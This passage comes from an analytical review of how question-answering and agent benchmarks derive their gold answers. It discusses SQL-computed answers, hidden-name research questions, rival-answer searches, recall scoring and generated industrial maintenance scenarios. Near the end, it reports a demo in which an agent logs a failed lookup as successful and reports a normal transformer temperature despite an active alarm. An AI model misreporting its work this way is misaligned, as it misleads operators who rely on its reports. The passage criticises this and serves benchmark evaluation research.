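A query that adds up the failures in the pump table is very short:

```
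SELECT SUM(failures) FROM seal_failures;
```

The database returns 2 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 13. The model can then write the question "How many pump seal failures did the plant record in 2025?" This question has only one correct answer, although 13 doesn't appear in the engineer's report or in any row of the table.

"Which pump failed repeatedly?" needs a definite standard in place of "repeatedly". The highest count is one possibility:

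```
SELECT pump FROM seal_failures
WHERE failures = (SELECT MAX(failures) FROM seal_failures);
```

The part in brackets finds the highest count, which is five, and the rest returns every pump with that count. The result has two rows, P-2 and P-3, so the question has to be "Which pumps had the most seal failures in 2025?" and the gold answer has to list both. A model given both rows has a reason to write "pumps" that it would not have if given only the engineer's remark about P-2. If the query sorted the pumps and kept only the top row, it would pick one of the two arbitrarily and hide the tie.

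The question about the replacement interval has no such repair. The developer can only drop it or add the maker's manual to the data.

### What the English can lose

Running a query doesn't test whether the English question means the same thing, as the Yukon Quest example showed. Let q_S be the query and q_E the English question. The gold answer is A(q_S), but the system under test sees only the English and has to work out A(q_E), so a sound question needs

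A(q_E) = A(q_S)

Many questions have the answer 13, and the model has to write one that keeps every condition in the query.

Suppose the plant's database also covered 2024, but the query counted only the failures in 2025. If the model wrote, "How many seal failures has the plant recorded?", a system that counted both years would answer the question correctly and be marked wrong. The industrial equipment example had the opposite mismatch, because the question specified 2019 but the query did not restrict its results to that year.

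A question can also leave out a definition it needs. Dragic and colleagues give an example, though they use it to demonstrate their question-answering agent and not as a benchmark question. A factory has to weld Monday's aluminium frames, and only station 2 is available. The job takes 936 minutes at the standard welding times, and the day's two shifts provide 960. At the times recorded over past months, with extra minutes for switching materials, it takes about 1,300. The answer to "Can station 2 weld Monday's aluminium frames in one day?" is therefore yes by the standard times and no by the recorded ones. An SQL program has to use one or the other, so if the question doesn't specify which, the gold answer is only one of two defensible answers, even when the query runs without errors.

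Dragic and colleagues call their question set validated, but the checks they describe apply to the SQL and its result. They report no review in which people or a second model compared the English questions with the queries. GTSQA's annotators made that comparison, at least for a sample.

The test scores are some indirect evidence that the wording rarely loses a condition that changes the answer. Starting from only the English wording, the best agent matched the gold answer on 88.4% of UFK-M's questions, which would be unlikely if such losses were common. Some of the remaining 11.6% are presumably the agent's mistakes. However, the model answering a question may make the same unstated assumption as the model that wrote it, and the score would then not reveal the missing condition.

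Developers can also reduce the risk before any model writes a sentence. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a way to build questions from databases of dated facts. The database's owner declares functional dependencies, which are rules that the values in some columns determine the value in another. In the pump example, a pump's name and a year together determine its number of seal failures, so a question that gives both has exactly one answer, and a program can check that the question includes both. The method also has a separate SQL condition for each of 13 ways two periods can be related, such as one coming before the other or overlapping it.

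### Rules that the tables do not contain

Another 34 of UFK-M's questions each name a rule or performance measure needed for the answer but deliberately omit its value or formula. The system has to look that up in the semantic layer and then query the tables. For example, one of the factory's rules sets the working day at two eight-hour shifts. A question could ask by how many minutes a day's work exceeds the capacity in the working calendar, and the system would have to find that this capacity is 960 minutes.

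Defining an everyday term in a rulebook lets a question use it without being underspecified. If the pump plant's rulebook defined "repeated failure" as three or more seal failures in a calendar year, "Which pumps failed repeatedly in 2025?" would have one correct answer, P-2 and P-3. A system given the tables but not the rulebook would lack the information needed to answer. The question would also become ambiguous again if the rulebook had two definitions of the term.

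The rules probably don't have to be in a graph. Dragic and colleagues compared their graph-exploring agent with an otherwise identical one that searched the written documentation and table descriptions. The graph agent scored only 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points higher, depending on the model. Dragic and colleagues don't give separate scores for the 34 questions, where the graph would presumably help most.

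### Marking without a judge

Of the 258 gold answers, 116 are tables, 84 are single values, 48 are yes or no, and 10 are lists. A deterministic matcher checks responses against them.

The matcher allows for rounding when it compares numbers. It also treats a percentage and the equivalent fraction as equal, so a system can answer 25% or 0.25. This avoids marking some correct answers wrong, as exact matching would. But if the matcher ignores scale, it will also accept 0.5% when the right answer is 50%.

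For tables, the matcher measures recall. If G is the set of gold rows and R the set of rows in the system's answer,

recall = |G ∩ R| / |G|

The gold answer to the question about the most failures is P-2 and P-3. A system that lists all four pumps includes both of them and gets a recall of 1, although half its answer is wrong. Recall doesn't penalise extra rows. A common alternative, F1, combines recall with precision, the share of the system's rows that are correct:

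F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The four-pump answer has a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is about 0.67. Recall does have the advantage that adding a harmless row, such as a total, doesn't lower a system's score.

Scoring by recall can also hide a badly worded question. Suppose the query finds one customer's late orders, but the question doesn't name the customer. A system that lists everyone's late orders will include all the gold rows and get full marks, so the score won't reveal the omission. If the question had asked for the number of late orders, the gold answer would have been wrong for the question as worded, and the system would have lost the mark.

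### Why it helps to invent the factory

UFK-M doesn't have Wikidata's problem of missing facts. There is no real factory beyond the records, so an order that isn't in the database doesn't exist. In the notation used for Wikidata, K and W are the same, and

A_K(q) = A_W(q)

This makes it safe to ask how many orders were late or which machines never broke down. The records are also frozen, so the gold answers can't go out of date. Because the orders are invented, no model trained before they were created could have learned about them. A model can still answer yes-or-no questions correctly by guessing.

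Complete records can still contradict each other. In a database of 64 tables, one table might mark an order as late while another gives it an on-time delivery date, so two reasonable queries would produce different counts of late orders. Generating the tables from simulated events can avoid this. *SynthCorp* (2026), a system for creating tests for data-analysis agents, places events such as daily sales on a virtual calendar and runs them in order. The same run produces the tables and a log of the events, and *SynthCorp* uses both to create its tasks and the programs that compute the gold answers.

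### Documents about invented companies

RAG systems usually search documents rather than tables, so two recent benchmarks invent companies and generate their emails, meeting notes and other documents from shared facts. The benchmarks determine their gold answers very differently.

Hamilton, Sun and colleagues (2026) compute the answers in *CorporateBench* from a knowledge graph. They generate a company's staff hierarchy, simulate 90 days of tasks, meetings and changes to the hierarchy, and put all of this into the graph. They then generate emails, agendas, minutes and calendar entries around pieces of evidence from the graph. The smallest of the four companies has 12 employees and 353 documents, and the largest has 10,210 employees and 232,692 documents.

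The 3,000 main questions come from templates, which are sentences with blanks for names, dates and other details. Manually verified SPARQL queries supply the answers. Single answers must match exactly, apart from capitalization. Lists get an F1 score, so naming extra people lowers the score.

Templates make the step from query to English easier to check, since people can review one sentence pattern instead of hundreds of questions. But an error in a template is repeated in every question made from it, and templates were one of the main causes of lost qualifiers in the image-question datasets. Hamilton and colleagues describe *CorporateBench* as human-validated, but their dataset card gives no error rate.

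A complete graph also doesn't guarantee that the documents contain the answer. If the graph records a meeting's date but no email or calendar entry includes it, a RAG system can't answer a question about the date from the documents. Generating the documents around evidence from the graph should make this rare. A generated email could also mention a meeting that isn't in the graph, and then a correct count of the meetings in the documents would differ from the gold answer.

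Hamilton and colleagues test models both with document search and with direct SQL access to the facts, which helps to distinguish a hard search from a bad question. In the document test, a search returns ten documents and a model gets at most five tool calls, so it can't count something spread over hundreds of emails, even if the question is clear. If a model with direct access to the facts also fails, the question's wording is more likely to be the problem.

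*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) has 500 questions about 511,962 generated documents for Redwood Inference, an invented technology company. The documents draw on a company overview, a set of major initiatives, a staff directory and a folder plan, though most use only some of these. For most questions, a model reads one or more documents and writes the question, the gold answer and a list of facts that a complete answer should include. The benchmark has no graph from which to compute answers.

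This brings back the weakness of questions written from passages, because another document in the collection may contain a different answer. Sun and colleagues expect this to happen among half a million documents and treat their gold answers as "revisable hypotheses". To find other answers, they ran three search systems on every question, and three LLM judges decided whether each document returned was required, relevant but unnecessary, or useless. They had generated more questions than they needed, so they could discard any that required a correction. This method finds alternative answers much better than asking a model whether a question seems to have one answer, but it misses any document that none of the three systems returns.

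For 20 questions, Sun and colleagues planned the evidence in advance. A model started from each question and wrote 4 to 10 related documents, spreading the facts so that no single document contained the whole answer. For another 20, the model wrote a near-copy of an existing document with some facts changed, then a question that requires working out which version is current. In both cases the developers know where the intended evidence is, though other documents could also contain relevant evidence.

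Some of the other instructions can lead to faulty questions or answers. For 125 "semantic" questions, the model had to avoid the document's keywords and limit qualifiers. This makes it harder to find the document by matching words, but a question often needs qualifiers to have a single answer. A keyword search system got 79% of the basic questions right and only 45% of the semantic ones. The missing keywords probably explain much of the drop, and vaguer wording may explain some of it. The gold answers to ten "high level" questions come from the company overview and initiatives, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may not fully support every answer.

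| | UFK-M | *CorporateBench* | *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented organisation | Bicycle factory | Four companies | One technology company |
| What a system searches | Tables, plus rules in a graph or text | Documents, or the underlying facts | Documents |
| Source of the gold answer | SQL result | SPARQL result | Usually a model's reading of documents |
| Who words the question | A model, after the SQL has run | Templates | A model |
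| Marking | Matcher, with recall for tables | Exact match, with F1 for lists | LLM judges |

### Too tidy to be a real company

Sun and colleagues used embeddings to compare their invented documents with real ones from their employer, the AI software company Onyx. The average similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours was 0.83 in both collections, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. But documents from different topic groups were more alike in the invented collection, with a similarity of 0.50 compared with 0.36 in the real one. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to the model's difficulty in writing realistic marginal and off-topic material.

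Sun and colleagues also list more specific oddities in the generated documents. Chats stay on the subject, with few of the tangents and misunderstandings of real ones. Timestamps follow patterns like 123456789, and invented companies often have names like "ACME". When a model wrote 100 documents from the company overview alone, an LLM judge found that more than 40 very closely resembled another in the set. Dividing the work into narrow topics reduced the repetition, but most of the documents still came from a cheaper process that had no access to the staff directory, so they mention employees who aren't listed there. A question about how many engineers the company has could therefore have different answers in the directory and the documents. To avoid this, Sun and colleagues took their questions about people only from the part of the collection that they had generated more carefully.

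*CorporateBench* is narrower in other ways. It has only four kinds of document and covers a single quarter, although it models the structure of its emails on those of Enron, a real company. *ENTLORE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about organisations, criticises existing company benchmarks more generally, including *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*. It argues that their answers generally rest on facts that a document states or a program can compute, whereas people at work often have to infer what nobody has recorded.

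Inventing a company removes some ambiguity from questions about it, but making its data messier brings some of that ambiguity back. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) describes a company whose data deliberately includes duplicate customer records and many inactive prospects, so the answer to "How many customers does the company have?" depends on whether duplicates and prospects count. In *SynthCorp*'s example of a simulated coffee shop, a new policy on staff drinks adds $0 sales to the transactions table, so the average drink price depends on whether those sales count. Real databases are full of such cases, so it makes sense to include them in a test, but the question or a rule supplied with the data then has to specify which records count.

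## Research questions that hide the name of their subject

A missing detail is usually a fault in a question, but people who test research agents often leave out the subject's name on purpose. A research agent is a language model that searches the web many times before it answers. If a question names its subject, the agent can search for the name. To make the task harder, the testers give several clues instead, and the agent has to work out what they describe.

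BrowseComp, a well-known test of this kind, has 1,266 questions. According to *LakeQA* (2026), BrowseComp's human writers started from a known fact and added conditions until no other answer fitted. They had to check that a few simple searches did not reveal the answer and that strong models failed to find it. The correct answers are short facts, so an agent's answer is easy to check.

Even careful writers overlook other valid answers. *FineVerify* (2026), which has a model check candidate answers in small steps, flagged possible errors in 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a variant of BrowseComp. Human reviewers confirmed 10 of these errors. For one question, several teams met every condition because a player had previously belonged to more than one. Qiu and colleagues also report, without giving a count, that many BrowseComp questions seem to have several plausible answers.

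### Why vaguer clues let in more answers

*FORT-Searcher* (2026), a method for generating such questions, asks for clues that are "jointly identifying but individually generic". Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, express the same aim in symbols. Let t be the intended subject and C_i the set of candidates that fit clue i. With M identifying clues, the question needs

t ∈ C_i and |C_i| ≥ τ for every clue, and C_1 ∩ C_2 ∩ … ∩ C_M = {t}

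The threshold τ prevents any single clue from revealing the subject. The last part repeats the answer-set condition that only t may fit all the clues together.

For example, an invented register lists 600 lighthouses, and a question describes one of them with four clues.

| Clue (invented data) | Lighthouses that fit this clue | Lighthouses that fit all clues so far |
|---|---|---|
| It stands on an island | 140 | 140 |
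| It first shone in 1863 | 12 | 5 |
| Its engineer also designed a railway bridge | 45 | 2 |
| It once burned down | 30 | 1 |

The year makes this question fairly easy, because an agent can look up the 12 lighthouses from 1863 and check each one. *FORT-Searcher* gives the example of replacing 1863 with "the second half of the nineteenth century". If 260 lighthouses fit the new wording, the agent has far more to check. But if one of them dates from 1871 and also fits the other three clues, the question has two correct answers, and the gold answer contains only one.

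Loosening a clue enlarges the set C_i, so it can add answers but never remove any. A writer who has read only about the intended lighthouse can't tell whether it adds any, because that depends on the other lighthouses.

The second half of the nineteenth century is a long period, but it has clear limits. Qiu and colleagues replace 2003 with "in the early 21st century", and readers may disagree about when that period ends. Unclear limits make a question underspecified, which is a different problem from a broad clue that can allow a second answer everyone would accept.

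A description can also seem exact but fit more than one person. *DeepResearch-9K* (2026) hides names at three levels. The lightest turns Beijing into "the capital of China", and the heaviest removes every name and replaces dates with phrases like "the mid-Victorian age". One of its examples for the middle level is "the mathematician who won the first Fields Medal", but Lars Ahlfors and Jesse Douglas both received the first Fields Medals in 1936.

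### A calculation about an unnamed mountain

*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) combines hidden names with answer-first generation. Each question describes one or more entities without naming them and asks for a calculation from their data. The subjects come from biochemistry, finance, geography, history and computer security. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, writes the questions and does much of the checking. The procedure has six steps.

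1. A program finds entities in Wikidata that have suitable numbers, such as mountains with a recorded elevation. For some subjects it takes the numbers from specialist databases, such as company filings. It chooses a formula and runs it on the numbers, and the result is the gold answer.
2. The program collects two-hop chains of facts about the entity, and the model turns each chain into a clue. A clue must agree with both the chain and Wikipedia. The question needs at least three clues from three different chains.
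3. The model writes a question that combines the clues with the calculation.
4. The program runs the calculation again and discards the question if the result has changed. It also discards questions that contain the entity's name or the answer, and questions that fail a check for ambiguity.
5. The model tries to answer the question ten times from memory and ten times with a browser, other search tools and a program for calculations. If at least half of the attempts in either set succeed, the question is too easy and the program discards it.
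6. The program compares the remaining questions by their embeddings and removes near-duplicates, starting with the question that has the most.

One example uses Mount Fuji and the formula for air pressure at a given height,

p = p₀ e^(−Mgh/RT)

Here h is the elevation, T is the temperature, and the other symbols on the right are constants. An agent has to recognise the mountain from the clues, look up its elevation and do the calculation. The question also has to state the temperature, because the formula gives about 64.8 kilopascals for Mount Fuji at 15°C and about 63.2 at 0°C, a difference larger than the 2% error that the scoring allows.

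Running the calculation twice on the same data is a weak check, because it catches a broken program but not an outdated elevation, which produces the same outdated answer both times. The ambiguity check is also weaker than Lee and colleagues' term "programmatic" suggests. The model gpt-oss-120b presumably judges whether the clues seem to fit only one entity, as in *IRB*, since Lee and colleagues write that it validates the questions and answers, and they list Wikidata queries for enforcing uniqueness as future work.

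As with *AA-Omniscience*, removing easy questions probably raises the share of faulty ones, because faulty questions tend to survive the filter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions (5%) are faulty, and the filter keeps all 50 but only 190 of the 950 sound ones. The finished benchmark then has 240 questions, of which 21% are faulty.

Lee and colleagues repeated this filter with another model, Llama 4 Maverick. The 89 questions that passed both versions had identical gold answers, which was inevitable because the program computes the answers before the filter runs. Lee and colleagues nevertheless treat the match as evidence that the answers are correct whichever model does the filtering.

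### What the annotators rejected

Seven experienced annotators reviewed the remaining 354 questions, and the paper's first author made the final decisions. They accepted 268 (76%) and rejected 86.

| Subject | Questions | Outdated or wrong data | Ambiguous | Facts the model invented | Other | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 76 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| History | 73 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
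| Biochemistry | 53 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 16 |
| Security | 48 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Finance | 104 | 22 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 35 |
| All | 354 | 30 | 24 | 19 | 13 | 86 |

The most common cause was outdated or wrong data, mostly in questions about companies, whose reported figures change every quarter. Lee and colleagues say that 84% of the questions are valid when these errors are excluded, but that figure counts the 30 affected questions as valid. Removing them leaves 268 valid questions out of 324, or 83%.

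The model sometimes invented facts in its clues even when it started from a correct record. Wikidata records that certain compounds occur in certain organisms, but the model wrote that the organisms produced them. It also called two unrelated capes "twin headlands" in one question.

In nine of the 13 other cases, the question identified the wrong entity. In the remaining four, the model shortened a two-hop chain. For example, Wikidata places the Nufenen Pass in the Lepontine Alps, which border the Uri Alps, but the question describes the pass as bordering the Uri Alps. Taken literally, a question with a false clue may have no correct answer, but an agent can often identify the subject from the other clues.

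The 24 ambiguous questions make up 7% of the total, which is fairly low for a test that hides names. One reason may be that the clues are quite specific, since the model had instructions to prefer unusual facts, such as that a city "hosted the 1964 Olympics". Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate of six models tested, identified 86% of the hidden entities but got only 20% of the answers right. The models seem to have worked from memory, since Lee and colleagues found that they most often failed by recalling an inexact figure. The names are therefore not very well hidden, and much of the difficulty comes from recalling the numbers.

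The true share of ambiguous questions could still be higher. Like *IRB*'s reviewers, the annotators worked from evidence about the intended answer, which makes other possible answers easy to miss. The annotators agreed on 76% of the 159 questions that had two independent judgments, but their Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.30. Ambiguity played a part in 15 of the 38 disagreements.

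### Searching for a rival answer

A query over all of Wikidata, like those Cattaneo and colleagues ran, can find every recorded entity that fits the clues. But it works only if each clue corresponds to something in the graph, and clues from ordinary web pages rarely do. Several projects therefore have language models look for another entity that fits all the clues.

Qiu and colleagues' BMGQ starts from the web page of the intended answer, such as Japan Airlines. A program follows the page's links to build a graph of related people, places, organisations and events. A model then turns the facts into clues, working inwards from the outermost ones, and makes the clues vaguer. If most of a group of models can still answer the question, the question-writing model rewrites it to make it harder.

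BMGQ formally requires that only one node in this graph satisfy the question. This is much easier to achieve than uniqueness in the world, because the graph grows outwards from the intended answer. The program also favours varied entities over similar ones, which produces more interesting clues. But when the answer is an airline, other airlines are the entities most likely to fit the question too, and the preference for variety makes the program less likely to include them in the graph.

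BMGQ therefore has a further check, which can go beyond the graph. Models answer the finished question several times, and the question passes if most of their answers match the intended one. Otherwise, the system splits the question into separate conditions and scores each proposed answer against them. The question passes if the intended answer scores highest. However, a rival answer that fits equally well can score lower if the evidence confirms every condition for the intended answer but leaves one unknown for the rival. The system also never scores a rival that no model proposes.

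Human annotators passed 87% of a sample, but Qiu and colleagues do not report its size. The failures typically had clues that were too abstract or did not narrow the possibilities enough.

*Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a more active search. Its questions are for training a research agent, not for a benchmark, but the problem is the same. If a question has two correct answers and the training data record only one, the agent can miss out on its reward when it gives the other. Zhu and colleagues attribute many such questions in earlier work to the hiding of names.

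Their method gives models three roles. The Generator writes two or three vague clues about the intended answer. The Attacker searches for another entity that fits them all. If it finds one, the Analyzer adds a clue that excludes it, and the Attacker tries again. This continues for up to ten rounds. In the lighthouse example, the Attacker would have to find the rival lighthouse from 1871. The Analyzer could then add that the intended lighthouse is now a museum, which would exclude the rival without restoring the exact year.

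Every new clue removes at least one rival, so the set of answers keeps shrinking. It may not shrink to one, because the loop also stops if the Attacker fails to find a rival that exists. The system then turns the clues into a finished question and obscures any names that would give the answer away. This can loosen a clue after the search for rivals has ended.

Zhu and colleagues reviewed 100 questions from their combined data, which also include questions made in other ways, and found that the answer clearly failed to match the question in fewer than 10% of them. This does not measure how many questions have a unique answer, because an answer can match its question even when other answers do too.

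Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SciLENS*, also make training data, from a graph of scientific papers and their citations. They replace the repeated search with a vote. For each question, a program randomly draws four models from a pool of twenty. Each model searches for evidence and checks whether the recorded answer is correct and whether it is the only correct one. The program keeps the question only if all four models confirm both.

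If each model had a 50% chance of missing a rival and their mistakes were independent, all four would miss it about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because models with similar training may try similar searches and overlook the same paper. Fourteen of the twenty models come from OpenAI and six from Anthropic, so about a fifth of the panels consist entirely of OpenAI models. Some models are also closely related, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

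### Why an unsuccessful search is not proof

A proposed rival is easy to confirm by checking it against each clue, but showing that no rival exists would require checking every possible candidate. A search that finds no rival is therefore evidence that the answer is unique, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search is at finding rivals.

Let r be the probability that a question has a rival, and d the probability that the search finds a rival if there is one. After a search that finds nothing, and assuming that it never reports a false rival, the probability that the question still has one is

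r(1 − d) / (1 − rd)

With invented figures of r = 0.3 and d = 0.8, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability from 30% to about 8%. If the search finds only half of the rivals, the probability falls only to about 18%.

Vaguer clues raise r, because more entities fit, and probably lower d, because the model looking for rivals has the same vague clues as the agents that will take the test. A search that finds no rival is therefore least reassuring for the most difficult questions. Pang and colleagues' method, which is also for training data, rechecks a question each time it loosens a clue. One model searches for a rival and another tries to solve the question from scratch. This catches some of the rivals that the looser wording lets in, but each loosening also makes the search harder.

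Developers can keep looking for rival answers once they start testing systems. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test with 300 human-written questions in its verified set, has people inspect every case in which a tested model gives a definite answer that differs from the gold answer. They keep the question only if the gold answer is still the only correct one. Testing another system can therefore reveal more rival answers, but this check misses any that no system gives.

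### Asking for every answer instead

*DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes ambiguity part of the test instead of requiring a single answer. Half of its 3,600 questions contain a name that several things share, and the gold answer covers every meaning. For example, one question asks which films were directed by cast members of *City of God*, which is the title of both a 2002 film and a 2011 film. The gold answer lists two films for the first and four for the second.

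A program builds a plan from simple operations on Wikidata, such as finding a film's cast and then the films its members directed. It takes the possible meanings of a name from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and runs the same plan for each. A model then turns the plan into an English question. The ambiguous questions have 3.3 meanings on average.

Ji and colleagues gave models a tool for searching Wikipedia and found that the models usually returned correct but incomplete lists of answers. On the ambiguous half of the benchmark, 91% of GPT-5's answers were correct on average, but it found only 48% of the gold answers and gave the exact set for 13% of the questions. On the other half, it found 71% of the gold answers and gave the exact set for 21%.

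This is a fair test of thoroughness, but a good answer can still get a low score. Someone who asks about *City of God* probably has one film in mind. If a system assumes they mean the 2002 film and answers correctly, it finds only two of the six gold answers, though these may satisfy the person asking.

Listing the meanings of a name also doesn't remove other ambiguities. One question in the supposedly unambiguous half asks which actors have appeared in at least three of Quentin Tarantino's feature films. GPT-5 gave two lists, partly because the two volumes of *Kill Bill* can be counted as one film or two. Only one of the lists includes Uma Thurman.

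Three annotators checked 90 questions from each half of the benchmark and, on average, judged 91.6% of the unambiguous sample and 91.2% of the ambiguous sample correct. These checks did little to test whether the lists are complete, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Under the instructions for the unambiguous questions, a gold answer is correct if every entity on the list fits, so a list with a missing actor could still pass. For the ambiguous questions, annotators checked only whether each listed meaning of the name led to at least one answer. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that Wikidata has gaps, so some lists may be incomplete.

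## Maintenance tasks for industrial AI agents

A benchmark item can also be a task for an AI agent with tools. In industrial maintenance, an agent might have to fetch a machine's sensor readings, forecast its power use and decide what work to order, using a different tool for each step. Such a task can lack a determinate answer even when all the machines, sensors and dates in it exist in the database.

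### Tasks written by engineers

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents 141 tasks, or "scenarios", developed with reliability engineers over 18 months. The tasks are based on records from a data centre's cooling equipment, mainly four chillers and two air-handling units. Agents have tools for sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and work orders, which are records of maintenance jobs.

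Each scenario has a "characteristic form", a written description of what a correct response should do and contain. Patel and colleagues call this description a "soft ground truth", and an LLM judge compares the agent's work with it. This method suits tasks with several steps, but the description doesn't always contain the answer and can rule out reasonable responses.

For example, in one scenario the task is to predict Chiller 9's energy consumption for the week of 27 April 2020. The expected response is that no forecast is possible, because the chiller's power input was zero from 20 to 25 April. An agent could reasonably forecast zero consumption, since the chiller was off, but the judge would presumably fail it. In another scenario, the task is to make a forecast based on data from the week of 27 April. The expected response includes recovering from "initial analysis errors", which an agent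 that makes no errors can't do. This requirement seems to describe one particular run.

Other researchers ran into a similar problem when they wrote code to answer 139 of the scenarios. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, the code failed only two, both about grouping work orders into bundles. The code grouped the work orders by date and got different bundles from the expected ones. Both groupings may be defensible unless the tasks specify how to form a bundle.

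Some tasks are designed to require knowledge that the agent has not been given. An expanded release of AssetOpsBench has 88 scenarios about ten types of equipment, such as electric motors, that the graph built on the original data does not include. The benchmark labels these scenarios non-deterministic. An agent has to supply an electric motor's failure modes from general knowledge, which is a fair test of engineering knowledge but not of retrieval.

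### Generating tasks for power transformers

In *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents*, Chethan Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2026) automate the engineers' work with a pipeline called ScenarioGeneratorAgent. They tested it on power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on the grid. AssetOpsBench did not cover this equipment. The pipeline uses one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and has three stages.

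1. **Asset profile.** A program looks up the transformers' IDs, sites, sensors, recorded dates and known failure modes in the database. A research agent also searches academic papers for information on faults, maintenance and standards. The pipeline combines the results with a list of the available tools.
2. **Budget.** The model divides the requested number of scenarios among sensor data, failure modes, time series, work orders, vibration and tasks that combine several of these. A domain can get none, for example if the equipment has no vibration sensors.
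3. **Generation, validation and repair.** The model writes scenarios from the profile. A program checks their format, tools and references to the database, and removes duplicates. The model tries to repair malformed or underspecified scenarios, and the pipeline discards any that are still invalid after a limited number of attempts.

A self-contained ("closed-form") scenario includes all the necessary readings, such as the concentrations of gases in a transformer's oil. An "open-form" scenario refers to real asset IDs, sensors and dates in the database, and the pipeline allows it only if a program can find them there.

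A self-contained task can have a definite answer if it also specifies the method. For example, to diagnose transformer faults with the Rogers ratio method, engineers convert three ratios of gas concentrations into codes and look up the fault for that combination. If a task gives the concentrations and names the method, a program can compute the answer in advance. But ScenarioGeneratorAgent's prompt tells the model to write a characteristic form that names the tools to use, and doesn't require a computed answer.

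### Carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide

Chethan Kumar and colleagues give an example of a generated scenario about Transformer 1 at a site called MAIN. The agent has to compare carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide (CO2) levels between 15 and 19 January 2024, using oxygen if the CO2 data are missing. It must then summarise the comparison and predict the next type of work order from historical data.

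According to the characteristic form, a correct response retrieves the gas histories, compares them, uses oxygen data if necessary and calls the work-order prediction tool. The form doesn't state any gas levels, the predicted type of work order or whether the CO2 data are missing.

The pipeline's checks do guard against absent knowledge. If they work as described, the transformer, its sensors and the dates are in the database, and the tools exist. Let R(q) be the set of records and tools that a task q refers to, and let K be everything available to the agent. The checks establish that

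R(q) ⊆ K

but this doesn't make the answer set A(q) determinate. The records behind "Which pump failed repeatedly?" were all in the table too.

The transformer task leaves at least three choices open.

| Wording | Possible meanings |
|---|---|
| "Compare" the gases | Compare their averages, peaks, trends or ratio |
| CO2 data is "missing" | There are no readings at all, or none on some days |
| The "next" work order | The first after 19 January 2024, or the first after the latest record |

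Suppose CO rose steadily from 300 to 380 parts per million over the five days, while CO2 stayed at 2,400. One agent could report that CO2 averaged about seven times the CO level, and another that CO rose by 27% while CO2 didn't change. Both answers would be correct and compatible, so this part of the task is open rather than ambiguous. But the characteristic form has no figures, so a judge could also accept an answer from an agent that misread the CO levels, unless the judge could see the mistake in the agent's logged steps.

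The other two choices can lead to conflicting answers. If CO2 readings were missing for one day, one agent might switch to oxygen for the whole period while another compared CO2 over the remaining four days. The next work order after 19 January might also differ in type from the next one after the latest record.

The instruction about oxygen may be there only to make the task harder. The prompt requires a certain number of "hard" scenarios, each with a condition, a fallback or an instruction for missing data. A program could have checked the database for CO2 readings on those five days and recorded which instruction applies. Oxygen is also a poor substitute for CO2, because engineers compare CO and CO2 to look for damage to a transformer's paper insulation, and the oxygen in its oil comes mainly from air.

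A narrower task could be to calculate the mean of all CO2 readings for Transformer 1 from 15 to 19 January. A database query could then compute the gold answer, as SQL queries did for the factory questions.

### What the quality score measures

Chethan Kumar and colleagues give each generated scenario a quality score out of 100.

| Part of the score | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | 20 | Complete fields, varied types, suitable category and length, no duplicates |
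| LLM judge | 30 | Answerable (10), tools available (8), suitable difficulty (6), specific and measurable characteristic form (4), clear wording (2) |
| Trial run by an agent | 50 | Plausible answer (20), suitable tools (15), steps completed without errors (15) |

A language model does both the judging and the trial run, which together account for 80 of the 100 points. Only 6 points are specifically for clear wording and a measurable characteristic form. An ambiguous task could still score well, because an agent can often give a plausible answer to one of the task's possible meanings.

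A demonstration of one of the new transformer tools shows the weakness of trial runs. A user asks about the winding temperature of a transformer called TX1 and supplies the readings. The agent looks up the equipment at MAIN, and the database returns only "Chiller 6", but the log still records the step as successful. The agent then reports a normal temperature, even though the tool also reported an active alarm. This was not one of the scored scenarios, but a similar run could earn many of the 50 points because every step ran and the answer sounds plausible.

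Chethan Kumar and colleagues used the score to compare a faster version of their pipeline with a slower one. Each version generated 50 scenarios in each of three runs. The faster version averaged 74.2 and the slower one 73.8, with standard deviations across runs of 1.9 and 3.0. Both averages are above 70, their threshold for high quality. With only three runs per version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 6 points either way, so the faster version could still produce slightly lower-quality scenarios.

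The faster version saves profiles for reuse, works on several domains at once, requests several scenarios in each prompt and rejects obvious failures early. Both versions ground their scenarios in the same database, so comparing them can show whether the speedups lower the score but cannot show whether grounding helps.

The paper's other experiments measure only running time. Generating 50 scenarios took 408 seconds with the slower version and 269 seconds with the faster one, or 51 seconds when the faster version already had a saved profile. Chethan Kumar and colleagues didn't test how quality changes when the database references, the literature search or the repair step is removed. They also didn't report how many scenarios each check rejected, and they didn't score AssetOpsBench's expert-written scenarios for comparison.

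They suggest human reviews as future work. A more direct test of grounding would be to generate scenarios with and without the database and have engineers solve each one independently. If the engineers often disagreed on a task even though none had made a mistake, that would show the task lacked a determinate answer.

### Answers from labelled data and experts

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) relied on experts to build *PHMForge*, a benchmark of 99 tasks about diagnosing machines, predicting failures and planning maintenance. They used no language model to write the tasks or derive the answers.

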